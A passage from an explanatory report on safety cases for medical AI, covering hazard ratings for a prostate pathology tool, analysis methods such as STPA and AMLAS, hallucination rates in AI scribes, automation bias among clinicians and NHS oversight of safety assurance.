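The rating of H7 is the least well supported. Jia and colleagues accept that a wrong Gleason score could lead to too much treatment, too little, or long-term side effects, but they rate its severity as moderate. They reason that doctors also consider blood tests and the cancer's stage before choosing a treatment, and that the grading module receives only slides that the detection module has flagged. The second reason limits how often a wrong score can occur but doesn't reduce the harm it could cause. If they had rated the severity as "significant", H7 would have been a major risk that the hospital had to reduce.

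The ratings are also inconsistent in how they account for clinicians' actions. The team estimated the probability of each software error rather than the probability of harm, because it wanted to describe the software before clinicians intervened. But the severity of H8 depends on pathologists carrying on without the software, and that of H3 depends on them looking beyond the focus of interest. The ratings therefore represent neither the risk without clinicians nor the risk that remains after they intervene.

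### A bow tie diagram for one hazard

A *bow tie diagram* puts a hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit its consequences. If all the controls are on the right, the team should look for a way to prevent the hazard.

H3 arises when the model picks the wrong area, and its worst consequence in the diagram is that the pathologist misses cancer on the slide. The manufacturer's testing and validation can make the error less likely. Once it has happened, the hospital depends on the tissue map, training that warns pathologists not to rely on one point, and the pathologist's own reading.

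In an earlier study of the software without the tissue map, a pathologist correctly classified a slide as cancerous but changed the answer to benign after seeing the focus of interest on harmless tissue. The team still rated the severity of H3 as negligible because its experience of the deployment suggested that pathologists would find the cancer anyway. It said it would have to revise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

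A short period without such an error is evidence about its probability but not its severity. If the team had kept the low probability rating but rated the severity as significant, H3 would have been a moderate risk, like H1. The tissue map may also give less protection than a separate control, because it comes from the same detection module as the focus of interest. For patient B the map covered the cancer, but if H3 and H6 occurred together, the map and the focus of interest would both direct the pathologist to harmless tissue.

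### What deployment revealed

The team compared its list with the hazard log that the manufacturer, Paige, had kept during development. Paige's log was much longer, but it had only one general hazard for errors in measuring or grading cancer. The team replaced this with four narrower ones. H4, H5 and H6 describe errors in the tissue map, which Paige added to the UK and European version and which was not in the earlier version that the FDA approved. H7 arose because the hospital used the detection and grading modules together.

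The hospital's decision to remove patients' identities created a new way for a result to reach the wrong patient. Its IT specialists added a control called *contextual launch*, which gives each patient a unique web link that the pathologist uses to open the results. The team judged that the new control roughly offset the new danger, so it left the ratings of H1 and H2 unchanged. It lowered the rating of H3 because the tissue map discourages pathologists from looking at only one point.

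Jia and colleagues conclude that deployment revealed hazards that nobody could have identified during development. The mismatch is their strongest evidence, because it came from a local privacy rule and a local IT system that Paige could not have known about. The four specific hazards are weaker evidence, because the manufacturer knew it had added a tissue map and could have listed how the map might fail.

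### The top of the safety argument

The team set out its argument in goal structuring notation:

- G0: The hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the suite.
  - G1 covers H1. It depends on G5, that testing, training, instructions and an additional tissue stain control the model's false negatives, and on G6, that contextual launch prevents mismatches.
  - G2 covers H2. It depends on G7, which makes a similar claim about false positives, and also on G6.
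  - G3 covers H3 to H7. It depends on G8, that testing, training and instructions control the model's other errors, with the tissue map as an extra control for H3.
  - G4 covers H8. It depends on G9, that measures such as automatic retries and error messages control failures to process slides.

G5 to G9 are all undeveloped because the evidence was to come from the hospital's safety team and the wider evaluation. The published argument therefore sets out what the hospital would have to prove but doesn't include the proof. It also has no goal about whether the hazard list is complete.

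G8 shows how much depends on the pathologist. For H4 to H7, the only controls the team lists are the manufacturer's testing, user training and the instruction that pathologists make the final decision. Once the model has made one of these errors, only a person can stop it from affecting the diagnosis. The AI button might help by hiding the output until a pathologist asks for it, but the workflow doesn't require the pathologist to read the slide first. The additional stain in G5 is also of limited help, because a pathologist would normally order it for tissue that already looks doubtful, not for a slide that seems clear.

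The team had no operational data on how often each error happened, so its members used their judgement to estimate the probabilities. The paper does not compare these estimates with a second team's ratings. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige, and another led the study of the software in the NHS. Their knowledge of how the software fails was valuable, but they also had an interest in the finding that every risk was acceptable. An independent team could test that finding by rating the same eight hazards without seeing the first team's ratings.

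### The same hazards on the NHS grid

The NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains the same five-by-five grid on which the invented hospital's missed nodules scored 3. The next table translates the team's ratings into the closest NHS categories.

| Hazard | Rating by Jia and colleagues | NHS likelihood and severity | NHS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: missed cancer on a slide | Moderate | Low, major | 3 |
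| H3: focus on harmless tissue | Minor | Low, minor | 1 |
| H7: different Gleason score | Moderate | Medium, considerable | 3 |
| H8: delayed output | Minor | Low, minor | 1 |

The two grids rank these hazards in the same order but set different requirements for the hospital. For H1, under the team's matrix, the hospital must show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Under the NHS grid, it must show that reducing the risk further would be impractical, which is harder if an option such as a compulsory first reading is available.

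The dispute over H7 matters less on the NHS grid. H7 is rated 3 whether a wrong Gleason score causes temporary or permanent injury, so the hospital faces the same test either way.

Only the NHS grid accounts for how many patients a hazard affects. Suppose a fault in the step that removes identities attached a whole batch of results to the wrong patients, and several died or suffered permanent harm. On the NHS grid, the severity would be "catastrophic", and even a low likelihood would give an unacceptable score of 4. The three-by-four matrix would still give a moderate rating, because it rates one death and several deaths the same. A hospital that sends slides in daily batches would do well to rate this cause separately from H1.

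### System-theoretic analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is the main alternative for systems in which people and software act on each other's output. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA is used to find unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. For example, Paige designed its detection module to find one type of prostate cancer. If a slide contained another type, the software could correctly report that it had not found the first type, and a pathologist could wrongly take the slide to be clear.

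*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies the method to diagnostic software in four steps. The first is to identify the losses to prevent, such as harm to the patient, and the hazards that could cause them, such as a clinician who relies too much on the software. The next is to draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what information comes back.

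In the third step, they asked whether each action in the diagram could be dangerous to omit, perform wrongly, perform at the wrong time, stop too soon or continue too long. They found 12 *unsafe control actions*, such as the clinician not properly checking the output or disregarding the software entirely. Finally, they looked for reasons each might happen and found 22 *loss scenarios*. For instance, an explanation may be technically correct but so far from how the clinician thinks about the case that it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

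The same questions would give a different answer for "early" in the Paige study. An early output may be harmless, but a pathologist who clicks the AI button too early sees the software's opinion before forming their own. Jia and colleagues discuss this kind of reliance as a topic for future research, but their table has no row for it. They could have found it by applying the guide words to the pathologist's actions as well as to the software's output. STPA makes it harder to overlook because its diagram already includes the clinician.

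Hagiwara and colleagues' analysis excludes poor data and model failures, so it could not replace the search that produced H1 to H7. Some of its safety constraints, such as the rule that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the software, only restate the hazard. The researchers also built a prototype screen with warnings and explanations, but they have not yet tested it with clinicians.

One proposed warning looks impractical. It would appear when two methods of explaining the model's output highlight different parts of an image. The researchers treated an overlap of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign of possible trouble. But across 40 images of moles and melanomas, the two methods that produce heat maps had an average overlap of only 0.13. A warning based on that comparison would appear on most images, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The paper's example of a worrying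 case scored 0.363, well above the average. The researchers did not report whether the model was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed.

STPA also takes time and specialist skill. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, radiotherapy department staff worked with four physicists experienced in hazard analysis. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes another radiotherapy team, of seven people, that began its analysis before its new machine had treated anyone and continued through the first year of treatments. That team could add what it learned from real use, which Jia and colleagues had little opportunity to do.

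### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds for machine learning

Neither method lists the failures typical of machine learning. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on them, ISO/TS 24971-2 (*Medical devices*, 2026). It explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning and adds no new requirements. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the most useful part of the guidance is a 15-row table of hazards, possible harms and controls that covers topics such as biased data and excessive trust in the output.

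Under CEN's final draft, *Medical devices* (2026), a team that cannot estimate the probability of a harm should rate the risk by severity alone. In the Paige analysis, Jia and colleagues gave H1 and H5 the same moderate rating, although H1 can lead to a missed cancer and H5 only highlights too much tissue. By severity alone, H1 would rank well above H5.

The draft also ranks controls by priority, with safe design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then information and training. For H4 to H7, this would mean looking for a change to the software before adding another training session. Such a change might be a check that detects closely spaced cores and withholds the tumour length until a pathologist has measured it.

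Teams should also consider failures that give the user no sign that anything is wrong. H1 is one of these, because the message "Suspicious Tissue not detected" looks the same whether the slide is clear or the software has missed a cancer. The draft recommends that a team with knowledge of machine learning, data management, IT, software testing, usability and clinical work look for such problems. If the manufacturer needs to monitor performance or retrain the model to keep patients safe, its risk management plan should describe how.

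The guidance gives few numbers. NSF, which advises device manufacturers, notes that the guidance mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift but does not explain how to set them. Drift is a change over time that alters how well a model performs. The guidance also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, but NSF considers it unclear whether this exclusion covers a product that uses a foundation model only to sort images into categories. If the invented nodule tool were built that way, its manufacturer would have to decide whether the guidance applied and justify the decision in the risk management file.

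## Evidence that the risks are controlled

The unsupported goals in the safety argument for the Paige Prostate Suite depended mostly on testing the model and on a pathologist who checked its output. Other medical AI relies on the same two controls, which need different kinds of evidence. A manufacturer can test a model on stored images, but only a study of people at work can show whether they notice the model's mistakes.

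Evidence can come from hazard analyses, design specifications, tests and studies of real use, according to Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. They planned a safety case for software that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. They contrast an argument about risk with one about compliance, which treats a product as safe if its maker followed the technical standards. Few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so even a developer that follows the standards closely has few such calls to train the software on, and the safety case needs specific evidence about those calls.

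### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for gathering evidence about a model while its developers build it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version at the University of York as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of software that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. Each stage produces records and part of an argument in goal structuring notation. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a car's emergency brake and counted 34 records in all.

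The hypothetical nodule tool illustrates the stages. The hospital using it takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, 400 of which show a nodule.

In the first stage, *scoping*, the team describes the system, where people will use it and the model's job within it. The team then states what the model must do for the system to be safe, without mentioning any machine learning measure. For the nodule tool, the requirement might be that radiologists using it miss fewer nodules than the 80 a year they would miss without it. For the car, Paterson and colleagues suggest asking how many stop signs a careful driver would miss. They derive from that a requirement that the software detect a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.

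The second stage translates this into *machine learning requirements*, which are numbers that a test can check. Some concern performance, such as marking at least 90% of nodules with no more than a stated number of false marks. Others concern robustness, meaning that performance must hold up when conditions vary. For the nodule tool, these would include portable machines, patients who cannot sit up and nodules behind a rib. The team also has to justify the translation through expert review or simulation, because a model could reach 90% by finding every large nodule and missing most of the small ones, which are often the cancers that surgeons could still cure.

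In the third stage, *data management*, the team writes requirements that the data be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data come from machines and patients like those the tool will meet. Complete data cover the combinations of conditions that matter, such as small nodules on portable images. Accurate data have reliable labels, which for a nodule might mean confirmation by CT. Balanced data include enough examples of each kind, even though 99 of every 100 X-rays at this hospital show no nodule. The team then assembles three separate data sets, for development, the developers' own tests and independent verification, and logs how it obtained them.

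The fourth stage, *model learning*, produces the model, the results of the developers' own tests and a log of their design decisions. If several candidate models meet the requirements, the log should record why the developers chose one over the others. For example, one model may miss fewer nodules while another makes fewer false marks.

Next comes *verification*, in which engineers test the software on data that were not used in development. These data should include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. In the road sign example, engineers add simulated fog until the software fails its requirement, then check whether real fog could be that thick. They can also prove mathematically that very small changes to an image will not alter the output, but these proofs do not yet scale to many of the large networks used in industry.

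Difficult cases matter for chest X-rays too. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening* compared three AI products with the doctors who read screening X-rays first. All three detected more suspected cancers than the doctors did. But detection fell as the lesions became harder to see, most sharply at the lowest level of visibility, and a single average for each product would not show this drop.

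Measuring performance separately on difficult cases requires a lot of data. If the nodule tool marks 90 of 100 nodules on portable X-rays, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. A hospital that sees 400 nodules a year might need more than a year to collect 100 on portable X-rays.

The sixth stage, *deployment*, produces a list of assumptions about where the model will run, the results of tests on the installed system and a plan for monitoring it. In the road sign example, the car's computer can run only a compressed version of the model, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that version. Similarly, a hospital might find that its viewer shrinks X-rays before sending them to the nodule tool, and would then have to repeat the tests with the smaller images.

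A tool's results in a working hospital can differ greatly from the manufacturer's test results. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the output of one company's tool with radiologists' reports that other radiologists had reviewed. The output disagreed completely with the report in 52.3% of cases and partly in another 31.7%. The comparison also covered the size and density of nodules, and the reports could themselves be wrong, so these figures are not rates of missed cancer. Still, a hospital with figures like these could not rely on the manufacturer's test results.

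AMLAS has limits that directly affect medical products. Paterson and colleagues developed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and not for generative AI. It covers the model and its installation, so a team needs other methods for the rest of the clinical system. It gives no guidance on how to choose a threshold that is safe enough. It also takes a lot of work. Borg and colleagues produced a large safety case even though their brake only had to work in a very simple simulated setting. Paterson and colleagues are still studying whether the method leads to clear safety cases.

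### A hazard turned into a test: the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Experts disagree on the best doses for each patient, so nobody could test the system by counting its wrong answers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead used parts of AMLAS to test whether it recommended clearly dangerous doses.

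They started from the hazard that a patient receives far too much or far too little of either treatment. Expert clinicians then helped define four situations precisely enough for a computer to find them in patient records. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

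| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| A: mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (53.7%) |
| B: mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 times (2.5%) |
| C: mean blood pressure of 55 or less, and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 times (53.8%) |
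| D: mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 times (37.4%) |

The researchers applied these definitions to 984,269 decision points in a public database of intensive care records. Clinicians made one of the four dangerous decisions at 21,489 of them (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The AI Clinician did better than the clinicians in situations A, B and D, but in C the difference was too small to rule out chance.

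Festor and colleagues then changed how the model learned. The original version received a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. The new version also lost 30 points for each dangerous decision, an amount the researchers found by trial and error. After retraining, the model recommended 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made. Its estimated overall performance fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians scored about 0. Some of that fall reflects the new penalty, so it does not mean that patients would do worse.

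Replacing a vague worry about overdosing with four counts improves the evidence, because anyone with the data can repeat the counts. But the comparison with clinicians is less reliable than it looks, because the figure of 2.2% includes deliberate decisions as well as mistakes. In situation A, clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients who were less ill, and some probably tolerated a low blood pressure on purpose. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need an unusually high blood pressure. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data.

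The researchers also counted the model's dangerous recommendations on the same data they had used to train it, although the fifth stage of AMLAS calls for data that the developers have not used. The researchers did not estimate what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

The retrained model still made 18,929 dangerous recommendations, because a penalty during training makes a decision rarer without ruling it out. A separate rule could block any recommendation that matched one of the four definitions, and the rule would be much simpler to test than the model. Doctors would then need a way to override the rule for exceptional patients.

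### Invented and missing text in clinical notes

An AI note-taker can make too many different errors for anyone to write a short list of its dangerous outputs, so researchers ask people to compare its notes with the source and grade the errors. These include *hallucinations*, which are content with no basis in the source, and *omissions*, which are relevant content that the note leaves out.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a manual evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who describe it as the largest of its kind. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

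A low error rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain errors. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would put a hallucination in about one note in four, and a major one in about one in eight. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower both figures. The published rate is an average over 18 experiments, so it does not describe any product on sale.

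A hospital in Japan used the same two grades when it introduced AI drafts of discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. Twelve were errors of context, five of them major, and six were fabrications, five of them major. Reviewers found only one omission, in a patient's medical background, and graded it major. The counts are too small for a reliable comparison with the 44% in the larger study, but both studies suggest that a large share of hallucinations could affect care.

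Errors in lists of medicines are easier to count, because each entry is right or wrong. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a note-taker that could see as well as hear, using simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The note-taker got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or 2%. Of these errors, 10 were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries. It recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, and it replaced one drug in a combined prostate medicine with a different drug. It also got nine dates of birth wrong. These errors carry very different risks, so the 2% rate is of little use in a hazard log unless someone grades the errors by risk.

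Published error rates vary so much that a hospital cannot rely on one for its own safety case. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites Bednarczyk and colleagues' review of 30 studies of medical summaries and gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients, and only two tested the software on data from elsewhere. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes for primary care. All six left out information, and none was consistently free of errors.

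The result also depends on who looks for the errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated drafts of their own notes for wrongly included content, omissions, hallucinations and biased language. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also audited their own notes, and considered the product safe as long as someone examined every note before filing it. Self-audits can miss omissions, because a doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned chest pain will not notice that the draft leaves it out. A second person comparing the note with a recording would provide better evidence. That person should check for omissions separately, because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

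### Trials of clinicians who check the output

In all these examples, a clinician is supposed to correct the model's mistakes. The main threat to this control is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems the system failed to flag.

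Dratsch and colleagues measured the first form in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* calls the clearest of its kind. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

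| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not apply directly to a clinic, because the product was fictitious and its suggestions were wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, since radiologists would have less reason to be suspicious. The experiment also did not measure how often radiologists miss an unmarked nodule, which is the second form of automation bias.

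The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below its level without AI. It also reports that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. That is possible only if no more than 10% of unaided decisions were correct, so the figure may refer to odds instead. The review warns that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

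The effort needed to make a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels that they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. They were not clinicians making diagnoses, but the finding is relevant to the design of medical software. A note-taker that files a draft with one click but needs six to correct it weakens human review as a safety control.

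The effects of time pressure and low confidence are less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the earlier evidence on time pressure as mixed. It also cites research in which less confident people sought more advice. If that holds in hospitals, the junior doctor who reads X-rays alone at night may be the least likely to overrule the nodule tool.

Clinicians sometimes overrule AI correctly. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. On 86 occasions, at least five of them disagreed with the software, and they were right on 76, including 52 when the software had missed a fracture. This does not show what share of the software's errors they caught, because the 86 occasions leave out every error that most of them accepted.

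*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some specialists received an assessment prepared by a chatbot before they saw the patient. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received one, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. The trial did not test planted errors, so it does not show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

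People can also rely on AI too little. Sujan and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which software recognised cardiac arrests in emergency calls better than the operators did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the operators' recognition. They suggest that too many false alarms may have undermined trust, or that the operators were already too good to improve much. Either way, the software's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate operators would be when using it.

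One proposed remedy for automation bias is *selective prediction*, in which the software withholds its output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to ordinary AI advice or selective prediction. Selective prediction reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. This side effect is serious for a tool like the nodule marker, because an X-ray for which the tool withheld its output could look the same as a clear one. A hospital would need to test selective prediction as carefully as the original tool.

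### Calculating the residual risk

The invented tool leaves 40 of the hospital's 400 nodules unmarked each year. How many patients go home with a missed nodule depends on the *catch rate*, the share of those 40 that radiologists find for themselves:

missed nodules = all nodules × share the tool leaves unmarked × (1 − catch rate)

If radiologists catch half of the unmarked nodules, they miss 400 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 20. If they come to rely on the tool and catch only a quarter, they miss 30.

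| Catch rate | Nodules missed a year |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 0% | 40 |

The tool marks 90% of nodules in every row, so a test of the software alone would give the same result for a hospital that misses 8 nodules as for one that misses 30. If a new version marked 95% of nodules, it would leave only 20 unmarked, but radiologists with a catch rate of 25% would still miss 15 of them. That is nearly twice the 8 missed with the old version and a catch rate of 80%. The safety case therefore needs a measured catch rate, because a statement that "a radiologist reviews every X-ray" does not show how many of the unmarked nodules radiologists find.

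The hospital cannot take the figure from how well its radiologists read without AI, because people and software often miss the same nodules. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a study in which AI would have missed 68 nodules that radiologists found, radiologists missed 91 that the AI found, and both missed the nodules in a further 89 patients. The study gives no catch rate, because the first two results count nodules and the third counts patients.

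Measuring the catch rate in daily work is slow. Only 1 X-ray in 1,000 at this hospital has a nodule that the tool leaves unmarked, so an audit of 2,000 X-rays would contain two on average. A more practical test would mix 40 old X-rays, each with a nodule that the tool missed and a later CT scan confirmed, with many ordinary ones. The hospital's radiologists would read them all with the tool running as usual. If they found 20 of the 40 nodules, the true catch rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%, which would mean between 14 and 26 missed nodules a year. A catch rate of 25% would then be unlikely.

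Radiologists who know they are taking part in such a test may read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon, so their results are likely to be better than usual. The hospital could reduce this problem by spreading the old X-rays through ordinary shifts, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them. It should also report the night shift's results separately.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. In the comparison of three products for screening X-rays, the software made between 0.065 and 0.147 false marks per X-ray, compared with 0.002 for the doctors. At those rates, the software would make between 2,600 and 5,880 false marks a year at the invented hospital, along with 360 correct ones. Radiologists would have to dismiss about nine marks in ten. If they also dismissed 5% of the correct marks by mistake, they would miss another 18 nodules,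 almost as many as the 20 unmarked nodules they would miss at a catch rate of 50%. A reader test should therefore also include marked nodules.

### What the public evidence on cleared devices shows

Very little evidence of this kind is public, and evidence on patients' health is even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (PLOS Digital Health, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's summaries for links to the public trial register ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical literature for publications.

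Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, could be linked to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results on the register and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only nine trials reported separate results for groups such as women or older patients.

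The title overstates what the method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary and had no access to companies' unpublished tests, so their count of three is a minimum. The paper also describes all 34 trials as prospective (following patients forward in time), but its own table classes four as retrospective.

Other audits found more evidence because they counted more kinds of study. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had some clinical performance study when cleared. Among AI devices for orthopaedic surgery, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% had no clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. An earlier audit covered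 by MedTech Dive found 292 devices with validation data. Of these, 148 had prospective testing, including 22 with randomised trials.

The audits show that many manufacturers have tested whether their software gives accurate output, but few have published evidence on whether patients do better. The audits do not show that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, may need only a good accuracy study. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so this lack of outcome evidence may be common among medical devices. They also did not sort the devices by risk, so it is impossible to say how many should have had a trial of patient outcomes.

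A hospital writing a safety case usually cannot look up the evidence it needs about a cleared product, so it has to ask the manufacturer for it or produce it locally.

### How much evidence to ask for

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three steps for all AI devices. Manufacturers would test each device on varied past data before clearance, then run a study of at least 500 people in real clinical work around the time of clearance. After clearance, they would run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, with patient outcomes as the main measure.

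The order makes sense, but the fixed numbers do not suit every hazard. In the invented hospital, 500 consecutive X-rays would contain about five nodules. A trial of 2,000 would contain about 20, two of them unmarked, which is far too few to measure a catch rate. The paper justifies the first threshold partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, but that does not show that 500 is enough. A better starting point is the hazard log, which covers how severe the harm could be, how often the error might occur and whether anyone would have time to notice it.

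For a note-taker that only transcribes and summarises, a hospital could reasonably ask for an independent comparison of notes with recordings, with every error graded for severity. The hospital should repeat part of the comparison in its own clinics, with local accents and drug names. If reviewers found no major errors in 300 notes, the true rate of major errors could still be as high as 1%.

The nodule tool needs stronger evidence because a missed cancer can be fatal and an unmarked X-ray doesn't show whether the tool missed something. The manufacturer should supply results on data that its developers never used, with separate figures for small nodules and portable X-ray machines. The hospital should measure the tool's detection rate on past X-rays from its own patients. Requiring every hospital to provide a trial that counts deaths would be unreasonable, since each trial would need many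 hospitals and several years. It is more practical to compare how many cancers radiologists find with and without the tool, provided the safety argument states the assumption that finding cancers earlier helps patients.

The case for a trial of patient outcomes is much stronger for a system like the AI Clinician. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a wrong dose can kill within hours, and doctors have no agreed right answer to check it against. Developers could first run it silently beside clinicians, with a rule that blocks doses known to be dangerous, and then compare patients treated with and without its advice. Sepsis is common in intensive care and many deaths occur within weeks, so such a trial would produce results far sooner than one for lung cancer.

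## Who approves and checks a safety case, and whether the practice works

Someone has to decide whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough to put the system into use. In England, the manufacturer and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker. The officer approves the safety documents but usually does not decide alone whether the system goes live.

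*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a May 2026 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes how hospitals make this decision for prescribing software. NHS England told the investigators that a hospital's safety officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", which means setting out the hazards, the controls and the residual risk. The hospital's executives then decide whether to proceed. But NHS England's consultation on the standards describes the officer as providing "clinical sign-off". Some people told HSSIB that the boundary between the two roles was unclear.

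Suppose the safety officer at the invented hospital wants to keep the nodule tool off at night until someone has measured how many unmarked nodules the night staff find, but the executives want it on. If the officer's role is only to describe the risk, the executives can overrule the objection and take responsibility for the result, but if the tool can't be used without the officer's signature, it stays off. The standards make top management accountable overall, which favours the executives, but the hospital would do well to settle who has the final say in its clinical risk management plan before a dispute arises.

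### Checks from outside the hospital

The hospital is the main check on the manufacturer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that buyers should receive the manufacturer's safety documents on request. But HSSIB heard that some suppliers refuse to share them until the hospital has signed the contract, or demand a non-disclosure agreement even then. Once it has signed, the hospital has little leverage to make the supplier fix a gap.

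Hospitals often buy software through an NHS purchasing framework, which lists suppliers that meet its entry requirements. Suppliers declare their own compliance with DCB0129, and the framework's operator does not verify this. HSSIB found that people nevertheless treated being listed as a sign that a product was good or safe.

HSSIB found no national oversight of compliance. NHS England does not learn whether hospitals follow the standards and takes no action against those that don't. Some of its staff thought this was the job of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care providers. The CQC told HSSIB that it does not enforce the standards. It may be able to confirm that a hospital has a safety case, but it is unlikely to assess the contents because that takes specialist technical skills.

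Responsibility is also unclear when a hospital changes the software's settings. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that they answer for safety only until the hospital configures the product. In civil aviation, the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software, including its configuration. HSSIB describes a trust that adapted its adult prescribing system for children without clearly understanding the new hazards. A four-year-old girl received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions in one weekend, and a scan later showed a new bleed in her brain.

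NHS England sometimes intervenes directly. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a news report that NHS England ordered trusts to halt AI projects that posed a safety risk. Without such intervention, a hospital with a poor or missing safety case may face no consequences until a patient is harmed.

### A duty to have regard

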